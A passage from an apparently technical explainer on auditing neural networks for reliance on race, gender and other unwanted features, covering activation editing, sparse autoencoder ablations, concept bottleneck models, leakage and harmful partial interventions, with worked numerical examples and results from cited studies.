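Karvonen and Marks report that the average bias after editing was typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Under one of the four instructions, however, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 before it. With 222 decisions per group, this increase could be due to chance.

In preliminary tests, projection to zero also worked for Mistral and Gemma-2, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the Gemma-3 models' unusually large activations caused this. In such a model, both groups' average positions could be far from zero, which would make zero a very unusual value.

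The transfer from synthetic scenarios to real résumés is notable because an earlier attempt transferred poorly. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) searched two small models for sets of directions that represent race. Editing these directions reduced bias by about half, but those found with one prompt format worked poorly with others.

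### Does the model treat a college as a sign of race?

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a college can act as a proxy for race. They added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni network. They compared Howard University with Georgetown University, and Morehouse College with Emory University. The first college in each pair is historically Black and the second is mostly white, but both are in the same city and have broadly similar academic standing. The table gives the acceptance rates, averaged over the four instructions.

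| Model | Black colleges, before | White colleges, before | Black colleges, after | White colleges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.7% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 57.9% | 50.4% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.4% | 82.8% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 82.9% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

Before the edit, all four models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. Afterwards, the gaps were close to zero or slightly reversed. Karvonen and Marks infer that the models had treated the college as a sign of race. They acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, and that they cannot isolate race as the only cause. Still, they consider the effect of the edit their strongest evidence.

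The inference is plausible because the race direction came from scenarios that signalled race through names or stated it outright, and there is no obvious reason it would encode the prestige of Emory or Morehouse. If the models had favoured Morehouse for some other reason, most of the gap should have remained after neutralising the race direction.

However, the edit also shifted the acceptance rates of both groups in the same direction. In Gemma-3 12B, both finished about 10 to 12 points above the higher original rate, and in Mistral both fell below the lower one. If the edit only made the two versions of each résumé look alike, one would expect both rates to end up between the original two. In the test with names, both of Gemma-3 12B's rates again rose above the higher original rate. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates in that test mainly to the correction of bias,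 but that cannot explain why the model accepted more applicants from both groups.

So the edit may have made the models less sensitive to affiliations in general. To check, a tester could add a line unrelated to race, such as a professional certificate, and see whether it still affects the decision after the edit. The tester could also edit random directions by the same amount to measure how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model. Karvonen and Marks report neither test. Their formula also edits race and gender together, so attributing the result to the race direction would require another run that edits race alone.

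### Whether information is needed or enough

Removing a piece of information tests whether the model needs it to make a decision, while adding it tests whether it is enough to produce that decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws this contrast between amnesic probing, which removes information, and activation patching, in which the tester copies part of an activation from one run into another. Vig and colleagues used activation patching to give a neuron its value for "man" while the model processed a sentence about a nurse.

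Removing a concept direction and adding it can give opposite answers about whether a model relies on that concept. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant if either of two directions, one for race and one for postcode, has a high value. For an applicant with high values on both, removing the race direction changes nothing, because the postcode direction still causes a rejection. For an applicant with low values on both, adding the race direction causes a rejection. If the model instead rejects only when both values are high, removing the race direction gets the first applicant accepted, while adding it has no effect on the second. A tester who runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss the model's reliance on race.

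An addition test can also suggest reliance that never occurs in practice, because the tester chooses the step size. Fuentes and Mueller found that steering along directions for adaptability and collaboration significantly changed how likely a model was to hire a candidate. Yet without steering, accepted and rejected candidates differed little in their positions along the attribute directions. A sensible limit on the step is the distance between the group averages (2 in the loan example), because a larger step may produce activations that no real applicant would.

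Karvonen and Marks ran only removal tests. For the matching addition test, a tester would measure how far the Morehouse line moves a résumé's activations along the race direction, then shift the activations for a résumé that lists no college by the same amount in that direction. If acceptance rose about as much as it does with the Morehouse line, that shift would be enough to explain the college's effect.

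## Switching off features found by sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far work best when the tester already knows which concept to test. Karvonen and Marks, for example, computed their race direction from scenarios labelled by race. A tester who has never thought of a concept has no such labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need them. It is a second network trained to express the activations of the model under test as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature, or latent, has its own direction, and the tester works out afterwards what it represents.

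### Splitting an activation into latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here v₁ is the direction of the first latent, scaled to length 1, and f₁ is that latent's strength on this input. The vector b is the same for every input. The error ε is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. Training keeps the error small but also penalises the sum of the strengths, so most latents have strength 0 on any given input. Marks and colleagues' SAEs had 64 latents for every neuron, and on average no more than 215 were active at once. The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

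Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the SAE has a latent for female pronouns with direction (1, 0) and one for nursing with direction (0.6, 0.8). On one biography both latents have strength 2, so their contributions add up to (3.2, 1.6). The actual activation is (3.3, 1.5), so the error is (0.1, −0.1). To ablate the pronoun latent, the tester sets its strength to 0 and keeps everything else, which gives (1.3, 1.5). Projection to zero along the same direction would give (0, 1.5), because it also removes part of what the nursing latent contributes.

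If the tester forgot to add the error back, the result would be (1.2, 1.6), and a change in the output might come from the missing error instead of the missing latent. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this in some tests by adding the error back after the ablation. In others they leave it out of both runs, so that the runs still differ only in the latent.

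To amplify a latent, the tester adds a multiple of its direction, as in steering.

A new latent is only a number and a direction, so someone has to label it. To do this, Marks and colleagues looked at the texts on which a latent was most active and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They also asked volunteers, mostly machine-learning researchers, to rate how interpretable latents and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. For a task on biographies, the most influential latents averaged 81.5 and the most influential neurons averaged 36.0.

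### Estimating the effect of every latent

The indirect effect of a latent is the change in the output when the tester changes that latent alone. If m is a number computed from the output, such as a class score, then the indirect effect of ablating a latent with strength f is

IE = m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x)

Computing this exactly takes an extra run of the model for every latent on every text. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the gradient, which a single backward pass supplies for all latents together:

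IE ≈ (0 − f) × ∂m/∂f

This estimate assumes that m keeps its current slope down to f = 0, so it can fail for the same reason as TCAV. In the earlier example of a pneumonia score capped at 1, the estimated effect of deleting a hospital tag of strength 3 is 0, but the true effect is −1.

Another estimate, based on integrated gradients, needs more computation. It averages the slope at ten points between the ablated and the original value. In the example, the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true −1. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The simple estimate was generally good but too low in the earliest layers, where the averaged one was much better.

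### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these estimates in a procedure called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that used only gender would have labeled every training example correctly.

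They then used only biographies of male professors and female nurses to find the 67 latents with the largest indirect effects on the classifier's accuracy. They inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including one that was active on words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They ablated these 55 and kept the other 12, including one that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

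They scored the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is the share of these people whose gender matches the classifier's answer, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
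|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents ablated, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data ("oracle") | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also give the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern and for those who don't. The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After the ablation, the first figure fell to about 93% and the second rose to about 85%.

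The retraining used the same one-sided biographies, so the classifier could have relearned gender from any remaining traces. This happened to some extent in Belrose and colleagues' experiment, where refitting a profession classifier after LEACE widened the gender gap again. In the retraining described here, gender accuracy stayed near 50%, and the retrained classifier did about as well as the oracle.

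Finding the 55 latents required no gender labels. The SAEs learned their dictionaries from general text, the ranking used only the profession labels, and a person noticed the link to gender by reading what the influential latents responded to. If all the professors' biographies had come from one website, the same search might have found latents for that site's standard phrases. Balanced data would also have exposed the problem, but collecting it requires knowing which concept to balance.

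The experiment was not blind, however, because the researchers had built the gender correlation into the data and knew what to look for when they judged the latents. A shortcut that nobody planted might be harder to recognise, and the search cannot identify it if the SAE has no latent for it. Its influence would then show up in the error term, which has an indirect effect but no label.

### From a worked case to a benchmark

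In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took over the human's job of judging the latents. Its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The score is

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

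For the results in the table above, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so the ablation closed 86% of the gap. Karvonen and colleagues also tried choosing the latents by their effect on a classifier trained to predict gender. This is faster but needs gender labels, so it tests whether an SAE can remove a known concept, not whether it helps find an unknown one.

Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a better way to train SAEs. But success at editing does not prove that the latents match the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed parts of their SAEs at or near random values and trained the rest. On a different editing test, which measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with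 0.72 for fully trained ones. Their latents were also almost as easy to interpret (0.87 compared with 0.90). On artificial data with 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

A concept that is rare in the SAE's training text, such as the tag of one hospital, may have no latent of its own. A test of reliance can still use the latents that do exist. If ablating a set of latents changes the model's decisions and comparable ablations do not, the model was using the information in those latents, even if another dictionary would have divided that information differently.

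### A latent for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace applied SAEs to the clinical notes described earlier. The latents of the two Gemma 2 models already had published labels, but these were based on general text. One latent labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active in hospital notes on replacements of heart valves and tubes. Another, labeled as being about highway development, was active on blood vessels and dialysis, apparently because of words such as "bypass". A tester who searched these labels for medical concepts would have missed both latents. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical examples.

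To find latents related to race, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the latents whether a patient was Black or white. In both models, the most predictive latent was active on phrases such as "African American", on conditions that are more common among Black patients, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

They then amplified this latent while the models read summaries of 500 hospital stays and answered whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The new strength was

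f′ = f + α × (strength of the most active latent)

The share of "Yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and by 0.80 in the larger one. When Ahsan and Wallace amplified latents for white patients instead, the share changed by −0.01 and 0.09. The prompt also asked for the patient's race, and the models named the intended race in 78% to 100% of cases, so both kinds of steering worked.

The models also had to explain their answers, and none of the explanations contained a word such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one published example, the steered model gave the patient's race as African American and answered "Yes", but explained its answer by citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

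The two large numbers probably overstate the effect of race in ordinary use, though the contrast with white patients is striking. Ahsan and Wallace chose α on 100 other summaries by comparing the share of "Yes" answers with how unnatural the text became, which favours strengths that produce "Yes". The latent is also active on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so amplifying it may add a suggestion of violence directly. As with the Morehouse line, a tester could amplify the latent by no more than writing "African-American" into the summary does.

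### Ablation in simple and realistic tasks

Ahsan and Wallace also tested whether ablating the latent would reduce bias. First they asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, 500 times per condition. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black. The instruction in the third column was to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | No change | With instruction | With latent ablated |
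|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

So the latent contributes to the choice of race in these stories. For the more realistic tasks described earlier, the risk and pain-medication decisions, Ahsan and Wallace ablated every latent they could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

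The ablation barely changed the racial gap in the models' preference for "Yes" or "No". For fibroids the gap shrank by 0.05 from 0.51 logits, for high blood pressure in pregnancy it shrank by 0.03 from 0.18, and in the other three cases it stayed the same. The overall preference changed by only 0.01% to 2.9%, but that alone would not mean the ablation failed, since removing a small racial gap needn't change the overall preference much. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases and overcorrected in the fifth.

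Switching the stated race had already changed the models' scores, so this negative result doesn't show that they ignore race. It means the ablated latents carried little of the information responsible. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex tasks, the representation of race is more dispersed and more entangled with clinical concepts. The SAEs may also have fitted poorly, since they were trained on the base versions of the models but tested on versions trained to follow instructions.

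### When several latents carry one concept

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of AI assistants' personas, warns that ablating one latent can understate a concept's role if the SAE has split the concept across several latents. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* may report an extreme case of this splitting. Its SAEs isolated no race latents in a mortgage model, even though steering on race could influence the model.

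Ablating a feature can have a partial but specific effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined how GPT-2 chooses between two names to complete a sentence. The model usually had other ways to reach the answer, but ablating a latent tied to one name still lowered its preference for the correct answer by 0.67 logits on average when that name was correct, and had essentially no effect otherwise.

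*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared ablating latents in an image classifier with editing the input images. The classifier recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma picked eight latents for visible parts such as landing gear, cockpits and windows, and for each latent took the 50 image patches that activated it most.

Ablating a latent everywhere in the picture lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average and never changed the answer. Blurring the patch and its immediate surroundings changed the answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for an equally large region elsewhere in the picture. The latents therefore identified parts of the picture that mattered, but no single latent determined the answer.

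However, the blur removed everything in up to nine of the picture's 49 patches, including any other aircraft parts, whereas the ablation removed only one latent's contribution. A fairer comparison would ablate all the latents related to landing gear together.

As a control for the ablations, Sharma switched off a random latent, which had almost no effect. This control is weak because most latents are inactive on any given picture, and switching off an inactive latent changes nothing. Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control when they ablated sets of latents in Gemma 2. They compared each set with 20 random sets of the same size, whose latents were active about as often and as strongly.

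In one of their tasks, the prompt pairs certain trigger words with a label, and the model must give the right label when the words reappear. On questions that the intact model answered correctly, ablating nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The selected sets did more damage than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, though the smallest drop was only 4.3 points. These latents support tasks such as copying and are unrelated to undesirable features, but the same random-set control would also suit latents for race or gender.

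### Activity is not influence

A latent's label mostly describes when it is active, which may differ from what it does to the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a latent in Gemma 2 that is strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the text, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another latent makes words about hair more likely, although they are not what activates it most.

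Arad and colleagues measured how well thousands of latents tracked the input and how strongly they drove the output, and found that few scored highly on both. Latents in early layers tended to track the input, while those in late layers tended to drive the output. To find latents that drive the output, the researchers amplified each one in a neutral prompt and checked whether the words associated with it became more likely. Discarding latents that failed this check made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

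A latent can even have the right direction for a concept but never respond to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a tiny artificial model with known features and matched SAE latents to those features by direction. Two of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained SAE were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained SAE.

Ablating a latent can have no effect even when steering along its direction does. One cause is that the model stores two features in opposite directions along the same line. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the latent is active for only one of the two features, and ablating it doesn't affect the other. A tester who ran only the ablation would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that direction.

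The most common ways of choosing latents rely on their activity, such as ranking them by how strongly they correlate with a decision or by their weights in a linear classifier. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally do not determine what an intervention will do. Observed inputs show how the output responds only to combinations of activations that occur naturally, and an intervention can create new ones.

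Suppose a latent for a hospital tag and a latent for a dark border always activate equally strongly, because one hospital's X-rays have both. If the model's pneumonia score depends only on the border, both latents correlate equally with the score, so ranking them by correlation can't distinguish them. Ablating the tag latent, however, doesn't change the score.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a standard ranking placed first hardly changed that probability, whereas ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They selected this example afterwards because it was clear, but the broader results are consistent with it. Across four models, predictions from the gradient matched the sign of an ablation's actual effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17%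 to 35% for predictions from a linear classifier.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring. The linear classifier used only the activation at the end of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for a latent that was active only earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues counted this prediction as having the wrong sign.

How the latents were chosen helps explain why SHIFT worked better than the ablations on clinical notes. Marks and colleagues chose latents by their estimated effect on the classifier and then asked what they represented. Ahsan and Wallace started with latents that represented race and then measured their effects on the realistic tasks, which were no larger than about 0.07 logits. Ranking all latents by their contribution to the difference between the Black and white versions of a note would have been closer to SHIFT, and might have found latents that encode race but whose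 labels don't mention it.

Even then, the gradient only helps to choose candidates. When Guo and colleagues steered by up to a latent's highest observed strength, the gradient almost always predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents, so the tester still has to run the model with the latent changed.

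## Replacing concept values in models built on named concepts

The developers of a concept bottleneck model name the concepts first, then train the model to make its decision from them. A tester can change a concept by typing in a new value. With a sparse autoencoder, the tester has to work out what each latent represents once the autoencoder is trained.

### From input to concepts to decision

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the model from two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values. The second part, f, computes the decision from that list alone:

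decision = f(g(x))

They trained such models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Other models identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The training data must include the true concept values, but the finished model predicts them itself. The bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the X-rays, the bottleneck model's average error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%.

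To overwrite a concept, a person replaces its value in the list and runs f again. In the X-ray models, this means entering a radiologist's grade. In some of the bird models, f takes logits as input, so Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data to mark it present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it absent.

This replacement changes a value in the model, not the concept in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis without causing it. Overwriting the value for swelling can change the predicted arthritis grade, although making a patient's knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

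### Correcting an error and testing reliance

Most research on overwriting concept values is about correction, where an expert notices that the model has a concept wrong and enters the true value in the hope of a better decision. A tester who wants to measure reliance often has to replace a true value with a false one.

Suppose a model detects pneumonia from three concepts: a cloudy patch on the lung, fluid around the lung, and a hospital tag. It answers "pneumonia" if this score is positive:

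score = 2 × patch + 1 × fluid + 1.5 × tag − 2

The X-ray in the table has a tag and a faint patch that the model mostly misses.

| Action | Patch | Fluid | Tag | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | Pneumonia |
| Set the tag to 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.2 | Healthy |
| Correct the patch to 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.55 | Pneumonia |
| Correct the patch and set the tag to 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Pneumonia |

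Setting the tag to 0 changes the decision, so the model relied on the tag for this X-ray. After a radiologist corrects the value for the patch, setting the tag to 0 still changes the score by 1.35 but no longer changes the decision. A tester should therefore start from the model's own concept values, because corrected values can hide reliance that would affect patients whose values nobody corrects.

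Overwriting concept values is informative only if the values represent what their names suggest. In most of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models, correcting just two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained the concept predictor and the final predictor together and gave little weight to concept accuracy, entering the true values slightly increased the error. Before testing reliance, it is therefore useful to check whether correcting concept values reduces the error on cases where the true values are known.

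### Unwanted concepts on the list

In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a bottleneck model relied on colour. They altered dSprites, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, so that an object's colour correlated strongly with its class. In a standard bottleneck model, changing the colour concept had an average causal effect of 0.17 on the prediction. The effects of the three shape concepts were 0.13 to 0.16, so the prediction depended on the misleading colour about as much as on each shape.

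They also trained a model on a second task. Given a different target class, it had to propose a small change to the concepts that would produce that class. This training favours decision rules that depend on few concepts. The effect of colour fell to 0.02, while the effects of the shapes rose to between 0.18 and 0.32.

Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an unwanted concept in a bottleneck model that plays the video game Pong. The model computes its moves from named properties of the objects on the screen, and its decision rules used the vertical position of the opponent's paddle. The researchers note that the ball flickers, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal. When they ran their agents in a version of the game without the opponent, performance collapsed, as it did for ordinary deep networks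 trained on the original game. Those networks probably used a similar shortcut, but only the bottleneck model had rules that let a person see it.

### Leakage

In both cases, the list of concepts included the unwanted one. A list written by radiologists would normally contain only medical findings, so a hospital tag could affect the decision only by changing the predicted value of one of those findings. This is a form of leakage, in which a concept's predicted value carries information that does not belong to it.

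Suppose a pneumonia model gives a clearly visible patch the value 0.95 if the X-ray has a tag and 0.75 if it does not. Both values round to 1, so the model's accuracy on this concept is perfect. But if the score is 10 × patch − 8.5, the X-ray with the tag scores 1 and the other scores −1, so the tag decides the diagnosis. Suppose "tag" is also on the list of concepts, but f, which computes the score, gives it a weight of zero. A tester who switches this concept on and off will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the tag. Pasting a tag onto the X-ray itself would reveal the mistake, because it would change the patch value.

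The same doubt applies to Dominici and colleagues' figure of 0.02. It measures the effect of the colour concept's value, and information about colour could still have reached the decision through the values for shape.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct answer, c is the set of true yes-or-no concept values, and ĉ is the set of predicted values. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about y. If half the patients with a patch have pneumonia, knowing there is a patch leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If all the patients with pneumonia have tagged X-rays and none of the others do, the predicted values 0.95 and 0.75 remove that uncertainty completely, so the leakage is 1 bit.

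This number measures how much extra information the values carry, but not what that information is about. A value of 0.95 might also mean that the patch is large, which a doctor would want the model to consider. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be benign, since leaked information can make up for task-relevant concepts missing from the list. So a model with a lot of leakage isn't necessarily relying on undesirable features, but an auditor can't rule that out by overwriting concepts alone.

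One remedy is to round the concept values before f reads them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models. In the example, rounding makes the two X-rays identical. Rounding does not help if the tag changes the rounded value, for instance because g reports a patch on every tagged X-ray. Checking how accurately g predicts the concepts may not reveal this fault. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can score well by using a misleading correlation if that correlation also holds in the validation data.

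Some models also have a side channel, a path that carries information from the input to the decision without passing through the concepts. This makes up for an incomplete list of concepts, but Koh and colleagues note that it also prevents a clean intervention on a single concept, because the side channel may carry information about that concept too.

### Two checks for leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that requires retraining. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the labels are unrelated to the pictures. A model that can use only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. An older design that reads continuous concept scores did much better than chance, so it was using information other than the concepts.

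*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs no retraining. The researchers generate pictures of two types of fictional robots, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees. They write the rule that determines the type, so they know which concepts matter. With the right concepts, a bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate on its own and 92.0% after its concepts were perfectly corrected, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

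A bottleneck model trained on concept labels from CLIP was 71.9% accurate without intervention, but correcting every concept lowered its accuracy to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount even though rounding didn't change which concepts the model predicted were present, so the model had been using the exact values.

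Rounding also discards legitimate information, since a value of 0.55 indicates more uncertainty than 0.99. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) therefore explores ways to reduce leakage while keeping this information. But losing it can hardly be the only reason accuracy falls to nearly 50% on a two-class task.

The robots also show the limits of an incomplete list of concepts. In one version, the concepts covered six of the ten kinds of feet, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even with every concept value corrected, the model was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

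### Removing concepts and retraining

If a model relies on an unwanted concept, its developers can delete that concept from the model's list. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why this may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that depended heavily on the deleted concept may have little other information to base its predictions on.

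Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after a person has marked the unwanted concepts. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the person rejects the background. The training set has 90 waterbirds on water, 10 waterbirds on land, 10 landbirds on water and 90 landbirds on land. CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the bird labels, so that each combination makes up about 25% of the copy. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a given combination of label and background came from the shuffled copy. Each picture gets the weight

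u = η / (1 − η)

If the estimates are exact, this weight is the combination's share of the shuffled data divided by its share of the real data. A waterbird on land gets 25/5 = 5 and a waterbird on water gets 25/45 = 0.56. The 10 rare pictures then have the same total weight as the 90 common ones, so the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also mixes images of the rejected concepts into pictures with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.

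Six people marked unwanted concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net's concepts are typical image patches, and Post-hoc CBM's are words that it matches to images using CLIP. Neither needs human concept labels for training. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. MetaShift is another image dataset with known misleading correlations.

| Model and pictures | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
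|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. After people removed background concepts such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining led the model to rely on other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

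CBDebug did best in three of the four cases. For waterbirds in Post-hoc CBM, the weights alone did slightly better, and the results varied widely between runs. The method can also lower average accuracy. On a set of celebrity faces, where a language model marked the concepts, accuracy in the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Developers can also delete a concept that matters. In the robot task, knees are part of the true rule, but the model detects them no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight for knees to zero, accuracy without corrections rose, so the change would have looked like an improvement in an ordinary accuracy check. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the original model, which was more accurate after the corrections.

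### When true values make the answer worse

An expert rarely has time to correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the model's prediction worse. Suppose a model misses a patch on the lung but wrongly detects fluid, and the two errors cancel out to give the right diagnosis. If a radiologist corrects only the fluid, the model may then give the wrong diagnosis.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

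harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before

The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Verghese and colleagues prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage. Roughly, those conditions require the side channel to contain whatever the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept to stay in that concept's value. The conditions do not determine how f responds to a combination of values that never occurred in training.

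Verghese and colleagues measured the harm on bird photographs. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and, for each list, trained three models with a side channel. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting every concept did help a model trained to do well once all the concepts are correct, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a training penalty for every correction that increases the loss reduced this share to 51.4% and hardly changed the accuracy.

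The 91.2% figure includes even tiny increases, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. Without the penalty, the largest increase for each list averaged 0.0054. For comparison, the bird models in *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which follow the same design, had a loss of about 0.74 before any correction.

Lai and colleagues also question whether less harm means better corrections. They separate the harm from the gain, which is the average reduction in loss from corrections that help:

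loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − gain

A model that ignores every correction avoids the harm corrections can do, but it also gets no gain from them. On breast ultrasound images, Lai and colleagues compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one, starting both from the same uncorrected predictions. Worst-case training reduced the harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced the gain by more. On one set of images, the harm fell by 0.039 and the gain by 0.073, so the loss after correction rose by 0.034. These models predicted the concepts poorly, and models that predict them better might give a different result.

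Lai and colleagues then repeated the bird experiment with Verghese and colleagues' penalty. For all 80 lists, the penalty reduced the harm but raised the loss after correction, mostly because the models' predictions were already worse before any correction. The penalty also made the models respond less to corrections. Shrinking the unpenalised model's response, typically to about 13% of its original size, could match the largest harm seen with the penalty and gave a lower loss than the penalty did.

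Tests of reliance measure how f responds to overwritten concept values. If training has made that response weak, switching an unwanted concept will have little effect, even though the model may still use the concept through its side channel.

### Opening an ordinary network

Most networks have no list of concepts to overwrite. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, add one to a finished network, using a small set of examples with concept labels:

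1. Train a probe to predict the concept values from the activation z in one layer.
2. Choose the desired concept values, then search for a new activation z′ that is close to z and from which the probe reads those values.
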